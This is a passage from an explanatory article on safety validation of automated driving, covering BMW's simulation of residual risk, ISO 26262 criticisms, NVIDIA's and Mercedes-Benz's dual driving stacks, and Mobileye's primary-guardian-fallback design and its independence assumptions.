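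Data from customers' cars show how often each condition occurs and which ones occur together. This matters because a single condition can harm the system in two ways. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance, so an analysis that treats these effects as unrelated underestimates the risk. The team records these links in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each quantity.

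For the failure rates, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times on a test track. The example reuses the counts from the pedestrian vote, so the estimated miss rates are again 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. (The paper prints them as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 at this point, which is a slip.)

### Simulating the remaining risk

A computer then draws 100,000 random encounters from the Bayesian network. Each encounter has a stopped car or truck, its position, the BMW's speed and a detection distance for each sensor. The computer uses these values to calculate whether the BMW collides and, if so, at what speed.

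Suppose the BMW is driving at 60 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s² and takes half a second to react. To stop in time, it must request braking at least 28 metres before the stopped vehicle. The lidar detects the vehicle at 40 metres, the camera at 22 and the radar at 15. The lidar requests braking at 28 metres, but the vote requires a second request, which the camera makes at 22 metres. After the half-second delay, 13.7 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the vehicle at about 33 km/h. If the engineers had recorded only whether each channel passed or failed the 28-metre mark, they would have had to count this as a collision at 60 km/h.

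Formulas based on accident data convert collision speed and vehicle masses into a probability of injury. In the example, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined.

Most of this risk comes from sensors that detect the vehicle too late. Two channels miss it completely in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, and even if every such encounter ended in a severe injury, these misses would account for only a fifth of the total risk. The simulated encounters suggest that speed is the main cause, because a faster car detects the vehicle later and needs more room to stop.

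The team limits how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because the customer data show that vehicles stop across the lane line mainly when that traffic is congested. It rejects two more obvious remedies. Most of the delay arises because the sensor channels wait for repeated detections before they react, but without that wait the car would brake unnecessarily too often. A lower top speed would make the function available much less often. Simulation allowed the team to make this easy change in behaviour before anyone was hurt, which would hardly have been possible by testing the finished car.

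### Where the framework departs from ISO 26262

The framework keeps much of ISO 26262, including its ASILs and its methods against software bugs and hardware faults, and follows ISO/PAS 8800 for neural networks. The simulation covers the errors that remain when everything works as designed. Werling and colleagues compare the simulation to the fault-tree analysis required by ISO 26262 for random hardware failures. They write one safety concept for both faults and performance limits because at Level 3 the same components have to handle both.

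They also criticise the standard because the level of risk it accepts is implicit in the ASIL table, so a team cannot replace it with a comparison to human drivers. A hazard gets the same ASIL whether the product has ten hazards or a thousand, although what matters to the public is their combined risk. The ASIL also tends to rise with the hours a system is in use each year, whereas a comparison per hour of driving does not depend on those hours. They propose that a future standard link each ASIL to a range of failure rates, as IEC 61508 does, and state the acceptable risk separately. The point about the number of hazards seems the strongest, because it applies to any automated car.

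Werling and colleagues explain their method but warn that they sacrificed some realism in the examples, particularly in the numbers. For the car on sale, they do not give the sensors' miss rates, the number of scenarios, the hours of test driving, the total risk that the simulation produced or the ASIL of each element. They say that the production design is slightly more complicated than the example. Its comfort channel combines all the sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback path when at least two single-sensor checks find a violation.

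The independence assumption is the weakest part of the method. The simulation accounts for shared conditions that the engineers have identified. The example treats complete misses as otherwise independent, on the grounds that the sensors work differently and the networks learned from separate data. The earlier experiments on shared errors showed that separate data reduce the overlap but do not remove it. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that models of dependent failures exist but that failures are too rare to estimate the dependence well.

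BMW also monitors the cars after sale. The paper describes, for example, a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet and can shut the function down on a stretch of road where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues say the system is operating within expected norms but publish no figures.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving software. NVIDIA describes it as an end-to-end AI stack for "core driving" with a parallel classical safety stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA calls the system "Level 2++", but SAE defines no such level, and the car is Level 2 on its scale.

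Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, lists several outside assessments, including two by the German inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. They cover quite different things:

| Subject | Assessment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's engineering processes for chips, platforms and software | ISO 21434 certificate from TÜV SÜD | Functional safety, because ISO 21434 is about cybersecurity |
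| DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | Conforms to ISO 26262 at ASIL D | The programs that run on it |
| DRIVE AV, the driving software | TÜV Rheinland assessment against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems | The ASIL of each stack and of the choice between them |
| The complete CLA | Top safety score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, a crash-test organisation | How the two stacks divide the work |

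An ASIL D operating system helps with freedom from interference, but it does not make the driving of the network running on it ASIL D. The assessment of DRIVE AV comes closest to covering the driving behaviour, but Kani does not detail what the assessors examined or give an ASIL for the computer hardware.

The missing ASILs matter because "redundancy" can mean several things. NVIDIA could rate the end-to-end network QM(D) only if the classical stack is ASIL D and can avoid every relevant obstacle on its own. NVIDIA's descriptions do not establish whether the classical stack meets these conditions, or whether its perception also uses neural networks.

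Little information is available on how the car chooses between the stacks. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that, during a demonstration, an NVIDIA vice president said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's, and that everything runs on one chip. This second-hand report from a technology website deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the selector has to compare paths for safety and comfort, a function that is hard to develop to ASIL D, and a chip failure could disable both stacks. That may be acceptable with a driver watching the road, but it would be much harder to defend in a car without one.

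eeNews Europe reports that NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz will run Level 4 software with the same two stacks side by side in a new S-Class, as a platform for robotaxis and chauffeur services. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that none of the European projects on NVIDIA's platform was running as a full commercial service as of October 2026. NVIDIA also offers Halos Safe, a framework that links test results and fleet data to produce evidence for regulators.

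### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye designed its arrangement for decisions that cannot be settled by a vote, such as where the lane runs. A *primary* system plans a path, a *guardian* checks whether that path is valid, and a *fallback* plans a path of its own. The car follows the primary's path if the guardian finds it valid and the fallback's path if it does not.

Mobileye's design differs from the doer/checker/fallback design above mainly in that its fallback is a complete self-driving system, not just a way to stop. If the guardian mistakes the bridge for an obstacle and rejects a good path, the car follows the fallback, which detects that the lane is empty and drives on. If the primary misses the lorry, the guardian rejects its path and the fallback brakes. If the primary brakes for the bridge, the guardian has to detect that the braking is unjustified, and the fallback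 then drives on.

The car therefore does the wrong thing only if at least two of the three are wrong. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz) shows that if each fails independently with probability at most ε, the car's failure probability is of the order of ε². Adding up the cases gives 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote, or about three in a million when ε is one in 1,000.

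The result depends on independence, which the slides state as an assumption. Mobileye's page on its safety methodology is less careful. It multiplies the camera subsystem's probability of missing an object by that of the radar and lidar subsystem, and uses the product to justify validating each subsystem separately against a much lower target. The product is too low if the same scenes are hard for both subsystems.

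Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras only and another that drives on radar and lidar only, so Mobileye can test each subsystem alone. In the production design, the camera subsystem is the backbone and the radar and lidar subsystem is added to it. Failure rates for each car, and for both on the same roads, would be the most useful evidence for the whole argument, but these documents contain none. They also give no ASIL for the primary, the guardian or the fallback, and no certificate for the driving behaviour.

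### Can statistics replace a conventional monitor?

Developers disagree about how much of the safety case should rest on explicit rules, though NVIDIA and Mobileye both insist on having them. Kani argues that a classical stack keeps the vehicle within safe boundaries while AI models deal with rare events. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz object to end-to-end driving because a network that imitates people learns common behaviour, which may be wrong. Most drivers roll slowly through a stop sign, so a network trained on their behaviour would do the same, and more data of this kind would not correct it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore use the rules of RSS to separate correct from incorrect driving, and accept an end-to-end output only as an extra component of low reliability.

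They also argue against feeding all the sensors into one network. In a simplified mathematical model, two sensors are easy to learn from and a third, representing the camera, is hard. Training on each sensor separately and taking a majority vote easily reaches an error of order ε². A single network quickly learns to use the easy sensors, then stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera alone. If ε is 0.001, that is a thousand times as long. The model is artificial, but it gives a concrete reason to train the channels separately.

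The opposing view is that a learned driver with enough data can become reliable enough by itself, and that its driving record will show this. Mobileye attributes this premise to Tesla, a competitor, so the description may be unfair. Werling and colleagues support a milder form of this view. They do not use conventional perception to check their neural networks, and they rely on statistics to show that the obstacle detection is good enough. But their statistics depend on redundant channels and a safe-distance rule, and they do not think a driving record alone would be enough for a safety case.

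*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the road testing needed to demonstrate an acceptable risk. Every approach had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. But if engineers derive the test distance for a highly automated car in the same way as for Level 2, it is too long to drive in practice. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. That amount is practical but too small to prove the lower failure rate that a car without an attentive driver needs, so the rest of the safety argument has to come from the car's design.

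Salako and Muhammad are more optimistic about operating data, which they think can strongly support a reliability claim if the records are detailed enough. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log shows only four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They show that even using such coarse data conservatively, by assuming the worst, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labelling the failures is also hard. When a monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise before calling the braking a false alarm.

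Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) also argue, in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, that better data would not be enough, because a car could crash less often than people do and still take a risk that no careful driver would take. They therefore require both a failure rate no higher than the human one and the elimination of unreasonable risks. In a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond*, Shashua gave a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk and two simultaneous flat tyres as a reasonable one.

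Both sides still need learned perception to recognise the baby, and statistics on how often that perception fails, even though a rule against driving over the baby is easy to write.
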